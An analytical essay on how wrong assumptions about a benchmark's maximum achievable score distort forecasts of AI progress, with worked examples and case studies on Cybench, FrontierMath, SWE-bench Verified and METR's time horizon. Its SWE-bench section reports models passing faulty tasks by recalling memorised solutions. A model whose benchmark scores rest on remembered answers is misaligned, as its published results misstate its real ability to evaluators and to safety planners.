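The forecast dates are much less accurate. The logit of 0.85 is 1.735, and the line reaches it at t = (1.735 + 0.184)/1.457 = 1.32. The true curve reaches a score of 0.85 at t = ln(0.85/0.05)/1.5 = 1.89, so the forecast is almost seven months too early. For a score of 0.90, the forecast is t = 1.63, but the true curve never reaches that score.

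Now suppose the forecaster wants to know when a system will solve 90 percent of the valid questions. The published score on that day will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the true date is t = ln(9)/1.5 = 1.46. A forecaster who believes every question is valid will instead forecast when the published score will reach 0.90 and get t = 1.63, two months too late.

This second error comes entirely from refitting. With the true slope and midpoint, the date for a rescaled threshold of 0.9 would be 1.46 regardless of the ceiling. The wrong answer keys lower every score by a tenth, and the forecaster mistakes that loss for lower ability. The fitted midpoint is therefore 0.13 years too late. The fitted slope is also slightly too shallow, which delays the forecast date by another 0.04 years.

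An assumed ceiling that is too low makes the forecast crossing date too early. With the ceiling fixed at 0.8, the best line through the logits of p/0.8 is 0.227 + 1.560t, and the forecast for 90 percent of valid questions is t = 1.26, more than two months too early. The table gives the forecasts for four assumed ceilings.

| Assumed ceiling | Published score of 0.85 | Published score of 0.90 | 90% of valid questions |
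|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 0.95 | 1.51 | 2.02 | 1.55 |
| 0.90 (true) | 1.89 | Never | 1.46 |
| 0.80 | Never | Never | 1.26 |

The assumed ceiling affects forecasts of published scores much more than forecasts of ability. Lowering it from 1 to 0.95 moves the forecast date for a score of 0.90 by almost five months, but moves the date for answering 90 percent of valid questions correctly by only one month.

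More questions would make the forecast more precise but would not remove the bias from a wrong ceiling. If each score came from 300 questions and the sampling errors were independent, the forecast date for reaching a score of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.18 years from sampling noise. Four times as many questions would halve that to 0.09 years, but the bias would still be 0.57 years.

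A longer record doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the forecaster waits a year and gets two more scores, 0.61 at t = 0.5 and 0.74 at t = 1, then refits with the ceiling still at 1. The forecast for a published score of 0.85 improves slightly, from 1.32 to 1.44. But the forecast for 90 percent of valid questions gets worse, from 1.63 to 1.77, which is nearly four months after the true date. The true curve has begun to flatten toward 0.9, and a fit with its ceiling at 1 can match this only with a shallower slope. The fitted scores are still within 2 points of the actual ones, but a careful forecaster might notice that the first and last logits fall below the fitted line and the middle ones above it, the pattern an overestimated ceiling produces.

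### Which way the forecast errs

The direction of the error depends on the kind of threshold:

| | Ceiling assumed too high | Ceiling assumed too low |
|---|---|---|
| Raw threshold (a published score) | Forecast too early | Forecast too late, or never |
| Rescaled threshold (a share of valid questions) | Forecast too late | Forecast too early |

Assuming a higher ceiling makes the forecast crossing date earlier if the threshold is a fixed published score, but later if it is rescaled as a fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling. This holds when the forecaster refits the curve to scores below the threshold and the target is at least halfway from floor to ceiling. The fitted curves nearly coincide where there are data, but beyond the data the curve with the higher ceiling rises above the others, so it reaches any given published score first. A rescaled threshold moves with the ceiling.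 With a floor of zero, 90 percent of the way up is a score of 0.90 if the ceiling is 1.0 and 0.72 if it is 0.8. The curve with the higher ceiling gains points faster, but it must gain more of them to reach its target and therefore crosses later.

Correcting the target without refitting the trend can be worse than correcting neither. Suppose the forecaster in the example learns from an audit that 90 percent of the valid questions corresponds to a published score of 0.81, but keeps the old line with its ceiling of 1. The line reaches 0.81 at t = 1.12, which is four months too early, whereas the uncorrected forecast was two months too late. The forecaster needs to use the audited ceiling for both steps.

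A correct ceiling can also mislead people who read a raw score threshold as a statement about ability. In the example, no honest system will ever score 0.90, but systems can solve 90 percent of the valid questions from t = 1.46 onwards.

### The same problem in psychophysics

Perception researchers faced this problem long before anyone forecast AI benchmarks. They show a person stimuli of different strengths, such as patterns of varying contrast, and fit an S-curve to the share of correct responses. The curve has the same four parameters as the trend model, with stimulus strength in place of time. Its ceiling is 1 − λ, where the lapse rate λ reflects how often people err for reasons unrelated to the stimulus, such as blinking at the wrong moment. For a long time, researchers commonly assumed that λ was zero.

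Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, showed that a single mistake can distort a fitted slope. In their illustration, an observer completes six blocks of trials. In the block with the strongest stimulus, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the 50th and guesses wrong, which lowers the score for that block from 1.00 to 0.98. The fitted slope drops from 1.045 to 0.560 if the lapse rate λ is fixed at zero, but is almost unchanged, at 1.062, if λ is free to vary.

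When the ceiling of an exam question's curve is fixed at 1, strong students' careless mistakes flatten the fitted curve. An AI forecaster who fixes the ceiling at 1 and fits scores by maximum likelihood would also get too shallow a slope once some systems score near the top.

Wichmann and Hill simulated 672,000 experiments with known answers. They varied the lapse rate, λ, from 0 to 0.05, along with the number of trials from 120 to 960 and the placement of the stimuli. They fitted the results either with λ fixed at zero or with λ free to vary from 0 to 0.06. With λ fixed, the estimated slope could be 30 percent too low, and the estimated threshold could be wrong by about 8 percent of the range of stimuli. This threshold is rescaled, meaning it is the stimulus strength at which the underlying curve, without guesses and lapses, is halfway up.

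Two of their results bear on AI forecasts. First, the bias stayed about the same size as the number of trials grew, so larger experiments gave narrower intervals around the wrong value. With 960 trials, the true value was often outside the 95 percent interval. Second, the threshold estimate was biased even in designs where every stimulus produced a success rate below 80 percent, so keeping the data away from the ceiling did not prevent the bias.

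Wichmann and Hill also tried fixing the lapse rate λ at a small nonzero value. This worked only if the true rate was within about 0.01 of the assumed one. They recommended letting λ vary between 0 and 0.06, and reported that this made the threshold and slope estimates essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials, even though the estimates of λ itself were poor.

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and confirmed that assuming no lapses causes bias. But significant and systematic bias remained in both the threshold and the slope even when the lapse rate, λ, was free to vary within the recommended range. Prins adds in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that the problem was worst when software chose each stimulus based on the observer's previous responses, and that freeing λ could increase the bias.

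*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a page on the website of Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting such curves, shows why. It simulates 3,000 trials, 600 at each of five stimulus strengths, from an observer who never lapses. The highest success rate is 85 percent. The true ceiling is 1, but the best fit has a lapse rate of 0.066, which puts the ceiling at 0.934, and the midpoint of the underlying curve is estimated at −0.29 instead of 0. The low ceiling estimate has moved a rescaled threshold too early, as the rule predicts. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 0.066 and 0.1 are virtually identical over the tested range and separate only beyond it. Even after all 3,000 trials, the range of plausible lapse rates is almost as wide as it was in the prior.

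Palamedes Toolbox recommends adding some trials with a stimulus so strong that any error must be a lapse. A forecaster cannot do the equivalent, because it would require testing a system far more capable than any that exists. Giving today's best systems very easy questions would measure their slips but would not find wrong answer keys on hard questions. The nearest substitute is to audit those answer keys.

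The narrow range for λ is also hard to apply to benchmarks. Wichmann and Hill could rule out lapse rates above 0.06 because an observer who lapses more often should be encouraged or replaced. Error rates on AI benchmarks range from under 1 percent to more than half, so a forecaster who lets the ceiling vary only between 0.94 and 1 may exclude the true value.

### A forecast of hacking ability

The choice of ceiling matters for forecasts of capabilities that people worry about, such as hacking. Pimpale and colleagues fixed the ceiling at 1 to forecast when AI agents would score 0.9 on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges.

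Pimpale and colleagues began by comparing six forecasting methods. Two predicted benchmark scores directly, as an S-curve in either release date or the amount of computation used in training. The other four used a straight line to predict an intermediate measure of general ability, either Elo or a summary of the model's results on many benchmarks, and then converted it to a score with an S-curve. The researchers backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, fitting each method to part of the historical record and checking its predictions against the rest. They chose the method that predicts Elo from release date and then the score from Elo, partly because of its results and partly because release dates and Elo ratings are public for most leading models.

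Those backtests could not reveal a wrong ceiling for Cybench because it was not among the six benchmarks. The published interval doesn't account for a wrong ceiling either. Pimpale and colleagues produced it by resampling their data 10,000 times, so it shows how much the date depends on which models are in the sample. If every refit has a ceiling of 1, the interval makes no allowance for broken challenges.

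Their forecasts give a rough idea of the slope. For agents running on the best publicly known software, they predicted a score of 0.66 in January 2026 and 0.9 in December 2026. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, that requires a growth rate k of about 1.7 per year. At that rate, an error of 0.01 in the ceiling would move the date for a score of 0.9 by about three weeks, and one broken challenge lowers the ceiling by 0.025.

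The table shows how the December 2026 forecast would have changed if Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a lower ceiling. Each new curve passes through scores of 0.10 and 0.35 on the same dates as the original curve. The best Cybench score was 0.35 when the survey that Epoch AI describes began.

| Broken challenges | Ceiling | Published score of 0.9 | 90% of working challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | December 2026 | December 2026 |
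| 1 | 0.975 | 7 weeks later | 2 weeks earlier |
| 2 | 0.950 | 4 months later | 4 weeks earlier |
| 3 | 0.925 | 8 months later | 6 weeks earlier |
| 4 | 0.900 | Never | 8 weeks earlier |

The calculation is approximate because the slope is reconstructed from two published forecasts. But it shows that four faulty challenges out of 40 could make the published target unreachable while shifting the forecast date for reaching the underlying ability by only two months.

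The best score by the end of 2025 was 82 percent, according to Epoch AI, compared with the 66 percent that Pimpale and colleagues had predicted for January. On the forecast curve, a 16-point gap at that level equals about six months of progress. The survey's median forecast was slightly less accurate, at 62 percent. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.93 on the 37 challenges it ran. The threshold had been crossed ten months before the central forecast date and two months before the start of the 95 percent interval.

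The later perfect scores rule out a wrong ceiling as the cause of that miss on Cybench. A more likely cause is a change in the trend, since the forecast relied mainly on models from before the spread of reasoning systems, which use extra computation while they answer. Pimpale and colleagues had warned about this limitation, and some of them thought their own dates too conservative. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, supports the reasoning-model explanation. It reports that recent models succeeded more often on hacking tasks when evaluators let them generate more text.

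The February score of 0.93 was too low. When Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview, it disclosed that its earlier grading had marked some successful submissions as wrong. In the corrected chart, as hugobowne transcribed it, Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, has 0.89, up from 0.79 as first published. Anthropic also ran 35 challenges instead of 37 the second time, which may account for part of the increase.

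Faulty grading of this kind creates a ceiling that an audit of the questions would miss, because nothing is wrong with the challenges. If grading errors alone had limited Opus 4.6's score, the ceiling would have been about 0.93, just 3 points above the 0.9 threshold. At that distance, each further point of error in the ceiling moves the crossing date by about ten weeks. For Opus 4.5, the correction from 0.79 to 0.89 equals more than five months of progress at the forecast's slope. Anyone tracking hacking ability through the published scores would have overestimated the models' distance from the target by that much.

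### What early and late warnings cost

If the forecast date is too late, safeguards timed to it arrive after the dangerous capability. A company that relied on the Cybench forecast and planned to finish its protections against AI-assisted hacking by December 2026 would have lacked them for ten months after the first model passed the threshold. The harm depends on who can use the model during those months and on whether a score of 0.9 on competition-style challenges corresponds to a real threat.

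A warning that comes too early also causes problems. Safeguards can get in the way of legitimate work. When Anthropic strengthened its protections against cyber misuse for Claude Opus 4.6, it acknowledged that blocking suspicious traffic might hinder honest security research and some defensive work. A company that introduces such measures too soon causes these problems for little benefit. It also uses staff time that could have gone to a more urgent risk, and if the predicted date passes without incident, its next warning may get less attention.

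In the worked example, fixing the ceiling at 1 makes the forecast date for reaching 90 percent of valid questions two months too late, and fixing it at 0.8 makes the date a little over two months too early. If safeguards take six months to build and the company starts six months before the forecast date, the late forecast leaves a capable model without safeguards for two months, while the early one means the safeguards are finished a little over two months before they are needed. For a capability that could cause serious and irreversible harm, the late forecast is usually much worse.

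A forecaster who wants to be cautious about a capability should therefore use the lowest ceiling that the audits and existing scores allow. Fixing the ceiling at 1 gives a later date for the ability itself than any other possible ceiling, though it can look cautious because it gives the earliest date for reaching any published score.

A wrong ceiling can also keep a rule based on a published score from ever taking effect, even if nobody makes a forecast. Suppose a company promises to add safeguards once a model scores 0.90 on the benchmark in the worked example. A model that solves 90 percent of the valid questions will score 0.81, and one that can solve all of them will still fall slightly short of 0.90 because of occasional slips. The company could therefore keep its promise without ever adding the safeguards. Setting the trigger at 90 percent of the valid questions would avoid this, provided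 someone has audited the benchmark and keeps the count of valid questions up to date.

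## Ceiling estimates checked against later events: FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

Forecasters had to assume ceilings for FrontierMath and for SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, while scores on both were still climbing. Later audits and higher scores showed that the ceilings forecasters used for FrontierMath were far too high, while those from curve fits to SWE-bench Verified scores were too low.

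### How FrontierMath's known error rate grew

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November of that year, when no model they tested could solve more than 2 percent of it. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20, a rate Besiroglu et al. considered comparable to those of other major benchmarks.

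That sample had 35 problems, according to a systems-analysis.ru summary of the technical report. Two had wrong reference answers, which matches the published rate of about 1 in 20. Reviewers also found six cases of missing assumptions. If those were in six other problems, 8 of the 35 (23 percent) had a serious fault. Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent intervals are wide: about 1 to 19 percent for wrong answers alone, and about 10 to 40 percent for both faults together.

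Epoch AI later gave an error rate of 7 percent for the original release of FrontierMath. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2 percent of the problems and used 10 percent as a cautious estimate of the error rate.

The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists more faults found in January 2026. Two of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, a separate set of research-level problems, were faulty. One had a faulty grader, which gave no credit to five versions of OpenAI's models that had answered correctly. The other had an error in its wording. Epoch AI also found that a public sample problem wasn't worded as its author intended, and that several models had correctly answered it as written.

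In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the benchmark, and the corrected version came out on June 12. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed another 5, together 43 percent of those tiers. For Tier 4, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrections and 7 removals.

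| Date of estimate | Error rate | 1 − e |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, second review | about 5% | 0.95 |
| Original release, as restated in 2025 | 7% | 0.93 |
| October 2025, cautious estimate | 10% | 0.90 |
| May 2026, AI-assisted review | about 33% | 0.67 |
| June 2026, full audit of Tiers 1 to 3 | 43% | 0.57 |

The gap probably arose because the reviewers missed errors, not from chance in the choice of the 35 problems, since 43 percent lies outside both intervals. If 43 percent of the sample was faulty, the reviewers caught about one in eight of the faulty problems when only wrong answers count, and about half when missing assumptions count too. Epoch AI described the errors found in the final audit as small but critical, which may be why expert readers overlooked them.

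Later scores suggest that the corrections were sound. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored 87 percent on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3, or about 248 of the 285 problems in the private set. Even if the model solved every problem that had needed no correction, it must have matched the corrected answers on at least about 70 percent of the other 123. FrontierMath answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions that are very hard to guess, so a model would rarely match a wrong answer key by chance. However, this evidence is weakened because AI systems helped with the audit and might share mistakes with the models that took the test.

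The evidence is stronger for Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page comparing that model with others, lists a best score of 100 percent on the corrected version. The ceiling of the corrected Tier 4 is therefore 1, unless the top-scoring system had seen the answers.

### A forecast that fixed the ceiling at 1

Before the audit, Epoch AI forecast FrontierMath scores in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI kept only models that plausibly had the best score when they came out, and rescaled each benchmark so that random guessing was 0 and a perfect score was 1. It then fitted an S-curve to the scores by date, without using other information such as training compute.

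Epoch AI acknowledged that wrong answer keys could make a perfect score impossible, but argued that this would have little effect on the fit because most of the scores were well below any such ceiling. In October 2025, when the best score from a single run was 29 percent, Epoch AI read the fitted curve as predicting a score of 70 percent in the first half of 2026.

The model's position on the logistic curve at that 29 percent depends on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1, the model had reached 29 percent of the ceiling, and the logit is ln(0.29/0.71) = −0.90. With a ceiling of 0.93, based on the 7 percent error rate, it had reached 31 percent, and the logit is −0.79. With the audited ceiling of 0.57, it had reached 51 percent, and the logit is +0.04. The model was therefore already past the midpoint of the curve, although its raw score suggested that most of the improvement was still to come.

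We can see how this affects the forecast date by drawing a logistic curve through two scores, 0.02 in early November 2024 and 0.29 in mid-October 2025. Two points are a crude substitute for Epoch AI's data, but with a ceiling of 1, the curve reaches 0.70 in early May 2026, within the period that Epoch AI predicted. The table shows when a curve through the same two scores reaches 0.70 if the ceiling is lower.

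| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate k per year | Published score of 0.70 | 70% of valid problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.19 | Early May 2026 | Early May 2026 |
| 0.93 | 3.22 | Late May 2026 | Late April 2026 |
| 0.57 | 3.57 | Never | Early January 2026 |

If the error rate had been 7 percent, ignoring it would have changed either date by about two weeks, so Epoch AI's choice to ignore it was reasonable given what it knew. At an error rate of 43 percent, the published target is unreachable, and models reach the corresponding ability four months earlier.

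### Right about the fit, wrong about the extrapolation

Epoch AI's argument is sound as it applies to the fit. Between November 2024 and October 2025, the curves with ceilings of 1 and 0.57 differ by at most 1.5 percentage points. The sampling error of a score in that range on 290 problems can be over 2 percentage points, so the data could not have shown which ceiling was right.

Even a few more months of data would not have helped much in estimating the ceiling. The curve with a ceiling of 1 predicts a score of 44 percent at the end of 2025, and the curve with a ceiling of 0.57 predicts 39 percent. The actual best score was 40.7 percent, according to Epoch AI, with a sampling error of about 3 points, which is consistent with either curve.

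But the argument does not hold for the extrapolation. By June 12, 2026, the first curve is at 77 percent and the second at 52 percent, so a ceiling that hardly affects the fit can change the forecast by 25 points eight months later. The uncertainty bands in Epoch AI's report don't cover this risk, since they reflect scatter around the curve and errors in its fitted parameters. Epoch AI did warn that the overall uncertainty was larger.

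For RE-Bench, Epoch AI made the stronger claim that the choice of ceiling had little effect on the extrapolation too. It set the ceiling at 1.5, the low end of the estimated maximum, and noted that scores were not yet near saturation. By the end of 2025, the choice of ceiling mattered. The best score was 1.13, which is 75 percent of 1.5 but only 62 percent of the other estimate, 1.82. The logits of those fractions are 1.12 and 0.49, a difference of about five months of progress if the logit grows by 1.5 per year.

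Whether the FrontierMath forecast came true depends on the version of the benchmark. Fable 5's score of 87 percent on the corrected problems in June 2026 seems to confirm that 70 percent was achievable in the first half of the year. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record on the old Tiers 1 to 3 to 50 percent, which is below 57 percent and so compatible with the audit. Fable 5 would also score about 50 percent on the old version if it solved 87 percent of the valid problems and failed all the faulty ones.

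The survey of AI forecasters has a similar ambiguity. Their median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, almost exactly the actual 40.7. But with a ceiling of 0.57, that score means the best model had solved about 71 percent of the valid problems, or 64 percent if it also matched a tenth of the faulty answer keys. Someone who treated the published score as a measure of ability would have seriously underestimated the model, even if they had forecast the score perfectly.

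This also tests the dates in the table. The curve with a ceiling of 0.57 reaches 70 percent of valid problems in early January 2026, which is close to what happened. It is less accurate later, reaching 87 percent in late April, about seven weeks before Epoch AI published Fable 5's score. The curve with a ceiling of 1 doesn't reach 87 percent until September.

Some lost points come from how the test is run rather than the problems themselves. GPT-5 scored 25 percent with the usual limit on how much text it could generate, and 29 percent when Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold. Epoch AI had to score Gemini 3 Pro as wrong on 10 of 290 problems because the connection to the model kept failing. If such losses persisted, they would lower the ceiling by a few more points.

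### Why the two figures of 57 percent prove little

Epoch AI had further evidence in October 2025 from running GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and counting the problems the model solved at least once. If this number had kept rising with more runs, most of the benchmark would have been within reach.

The table gives the number of problems solved, out of 290. The last column divides that number by 166, the approximate number of valid problems according to the later audit, on the assumption that the model never matched a faulty key.

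| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share of valid problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 51% |
| 2 | 101 | 61% |
| 4 | 114 | 69% |
| 8 | 123 | 74% |
| 16 | 130 | 78% |
| 32 | 134 | 81% |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added fewer solved problems than the one before. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50 percent of FrontierMath, however many attempts it had. Epoch AI also chose ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them.

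Epoch AI then combined all 127 of its runs of various models, which together had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 percent. Allowing generously for further runs, it estimated that existing models could solve at most 70 percent. That left 30 percent unsolved. Epoch AI subtracted 10 percent of the problems for errors and concluded that the remaining 20 percent were probably valid but too hard for existing models.

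The audit later found that 57 percent of the problems were valid. This figure could match the percentage solved in the combined runs even if many of the solved problems were faulty and many of the valid ones unsolved. The match therefore doesn't show that models had solved every valid problem by October 2025, or that the combined runs had revealed the ceiling eight months before the audit.

The two groups probably differed. Models had solved a larger share of the problems in the easier tiers. If all the unsolved problems were faulty, the harder tiers would have more errors, but the audit found slightly fewer in Tier 4 than in Tiers 1 to 3. Some of the unsolved problems were therefore probably valid but difficult. Because the totals are equal, models must have solved about as many faulty problems as they left valid ones unsolved. A model could plausibly solve a faulty problem if the fault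 is a missing assumption that most mathematicians would make anyway.

Tier 4 is a clearer counterexample. According to Epoch AI, models had solved 20 of its 48 private problems (42 percent) at least once by the time of GPT-5.4. About 60 percent of the 48 were valid, so a forecaster who used the share ever solved as the ceiling would have set it about 18 points too low. New models were also still solving problems that no earlier model had solved.

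The 57 percent figure also depended on which models Epoch AI happened to test. GPT-5 alone had solved 46 percent of the problems. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, added almost 5 percentage points by solving 14 problems that no other model had solved, and without them the total would not have matched the estimated ceiling.

The share of problems ever solved still gives a lower limit on the ceiling. If some of the solved problems were faulty, the old ceiling was somewhat above 0.57. If models matched 8 to 20 percent of the faulty answer keys, as on Humanity's Last Exam, the ceiling was between 0.60 and 0.66, still too low for a score of 70 percent.

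Most of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed 100 more times may have been faulty. In October 2025, 125 problems remained unsolved. If models had matched the answer key on a fifth of the faulty problems, about 100 of those 125 were faulty, so we would expect eight of the ten in the sample to be faulty. More attempts could not have distinguished faulty problems from very hard ones. Epoch AI pointed out that its test could miss hard but solvable problems. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of success.

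### A plateau on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real Python software projects. A model gets a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024. Three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older version, and OpenAI selected 500 that seemed free of serious faults.

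Progress slowed in late 2025. One online commentator fitted logistic and cumulative normal curves to four leaderboards for the benchmark, with the ceiling free to vary, and every curve levelled off below 80 percent. These ceilings implied that over 20 percent of the tasks were faulty, so the commentator didn't believe them and thought it more likely that progress was slowing.

Other forecasters had expected higher scores. Pimpale and colleagues predicted 87 percent for the beginning of 2026, and the median forecast in the survey was 88 percent for the end of 2025. The actual best score was 80.9 percent, according to Epoch AI.

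In its analysis of the survey, Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had capped the scores at 80 percent. Separate reviews had put the error rate between 5 and 10 percent, which implies a ceiling of 90 to 95 percent, and at least one model had solved 87 percent of the tasks in Epoch AI's own tests. Epoch AI concluded that models might still be failing some solvable problems, or that the shortfall might be due to chance.

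However, errors in a benchmark can lower scores well before they reach the ceiling. Take a curve with a ceiling of 1 that rises from 0.55, the best score when the survey began, to 0.88 a year later. Curves with lower ceilings that match it at the start of that year and a year earlier end at 0.85 if the ceiling is 0.95, and at 0.82 if it is 0.90. Error rates of 5 to 10 percent could therefore explain 3 to 6 of the 7 points by which the survey was too high. The effect is smaller if the curves start from 0.717, which OpenAI's o3 model had reached soon after the survey opened. They then end at 0.86 with a ceiling of 0.95 and at 0.84 with a ceiling of 0.90.

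### OpenAI's audit and the scores that followed

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress.

OpenAI ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. In 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks, they found serious faults in the tests or the description:

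- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One task required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, although the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1 percent had various other faults.

The 59.4 percent error rate applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 often failed. That is 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. A forecaster who applied the 59.4 percent rate to all 500 tasks would get a ceiling of 0.41, half the score that models had already reached. The correct rate of 16.4 percent gives a ceiling, 1 − e, of 0.836. The other 362 tasks may also contain faults, but o3 solved them consistently, so any faults in them do not lower the ceiling.

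In February 2026, a ceiling of 0.836 looked plausible. It would have meant that the best models had earned 97 percent of the achievable points and that progress had hardly slowed. With that ceiling, the rise from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months is a gain of 1.25 logits, compared with 0.35 logits if the ceiling is 1.

A forecaster who used the audit's 0.836 as the ceiling on published scores in February would have been proved wrong about a month later. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in late March, scored 93.9 percent. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0 percent and Claude Mythos 5 95.5 percent, according to figures from Anthropic's system cards collected by R&D World (2026).

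Mythos 5 scored 95.5 percent, which means it passed about 477 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI found faults in 82 of them. Even if Mythos 5 passed all of the other 418, it must have passed at least 59 of the faulty ones, or 72 percent.

Memorisation is one possible explanation, because the tasks come from public projects and their solutions are online. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

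Some faults may also be less serious than they look. A capable programmer who knows a project's conventions might guess the name of a missing function, and better models might do this more often without having seen the solution. That would reconcile the two error rates. If capable models pass between 39 and 70 percent of OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks, they lose 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's points on the rest, which is the range Epoch AI cited.

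Memorisation probably doesn't account for all of the recent progress. Mythos 5 scored well above Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, with 95.5 percent against 88.6. It was also well ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which OpenAI found much less contamination. R&D World lists the SWE-bench Pro scores as 80.3 and 69.2 percent. Anthropic has also argued that memorised solutions do not explain Mythos Preview's improvement.

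The new scores bear differently on each estimate of the ceiling:

| Estimate for SWE-bench Verified | Basis | Compared with a score of 95.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Curves fitted to leaderboards | Far too low |
| 0.836 | OpenAI's audit, using 1 − e | Too low for published scores |
| 0.87 or more | Tasks that some model had solved | Compatible |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | Error rates cited by Epoch AI | 0.90 too low, 0.95 borderline |
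| 1 | No allowance for errors | Compatible |

The score of 95.5 percent has a sampling error of about 0.9 points, so it doesn't clearly refute a ceiling of 0.95. Whether it refutes the audit's ceiling of 0.836 depends on how models passed the faulty tasks. If they did so only by remembering solutions, that ceiling could still be right for a system without those memories. The fitted ceilings are too low in either case, because the 418 tasks in which the audit found no serious fault already make up more than 80 percent of the benchmark.

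Counting only those 418 tasks also makes the forecasts look more accurate. If the model that scored 80.9 percent passed 31 of the faulty tasks, as GPT-5.2 did, it would have solved about 373 of the 418 valid ones, or 89 percent. Forecasts of 87 or 88 percent, which were too high for the published score, would be about right for the share of valid tasks solved.

### Errors in opposite directions

The FrontierMath ceiling was too high because reviewers missed errors in the problems, and nothing in the early scores could have corrected it. For SWE-bench Verified, the fitted ceilings were too low because a temporary slowdown looked like a permanent limit. This happened even though the scores were already high, which is when a fit should work best.

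OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found real faults, but the ceiling estimate 1 − e was off from published scores by about 12 points because models could remember or infer what the tests required. The gap was probably smaller on FrontierMath, because a model can rarely guess a long numerical answer.

On FrontierMath, assuming a ceiling of 1 made the forecast date for a published score of 70 percent far too early, because no model could score that high on the old version. The forecast date for the corresponding ability was about four months too late. On SWE-bench Verified, a ceiling of 1 did fairly well. Pimpale and colleagues expected 87 percent by the beginning of 2026, and a model had passed that mark by late March. The fitted ceilings would have ruled out that score.

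A small, targeted review of FrontierMath could have exposed the problem earlier. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had its engineers review the tasks that a strong model kept failing, because faults that lower the ceiling are most likely to be found there. Epoch AI had a similar list for FrontierMath in October 2025. It contained the 125 problems that no model had solved, and Epoch picked ten of them for further attempts by GPT-5. If eight of those ten were faulty, mathematicians who caught only half of the errors would have found about four. If the overall error rate were 10 percent, the same reviewers would have expected to find about one, even if every faulty problem was among the 125.

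## Ceilings fitted to measures that have no maximum score

Experts could inspect the problems in FrontierMath and the tasks in SWE-bench Verified to find out how many points could not be earned. But forecasters also fit S-curves to measures with no maximum score, such as the length of the tasks an AI system can finish. The fitted curve still levels off, though the level it approaches is a different kind of quantity from the ceiling d.

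The ceiling of a bounded score depends on the test's answer keys and grader, so it stays the same whether AI progress speeds up or stops. A plateau fitted to an unbounded measure is a claim that progress itself will stop near that level. No audit can confirm this claim, because it depends on future research, computing budgets and training methods. The possible error is also much larger. If the best pass rate so far is 0.80, the ceiling must be between about 0.80 and 1. If the longest task so far takes a person five hours, the plateau could be at six hours or six years, or there could be no plateau.

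RE-Bench belongs with the bounded scores in this respect, since experts can estimate the best possible result on each task.

### METR's time horizon

The main dispute over a plateau of this kind concerns measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50 percent time horizon, the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

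p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time t, h is the model's horizon, and β is a slope. When t equals h, p is one half. For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives figures from METR's report for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent chance of success on 25-minute tasks.

METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, so the fitted trend is exponential. In 2025 it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

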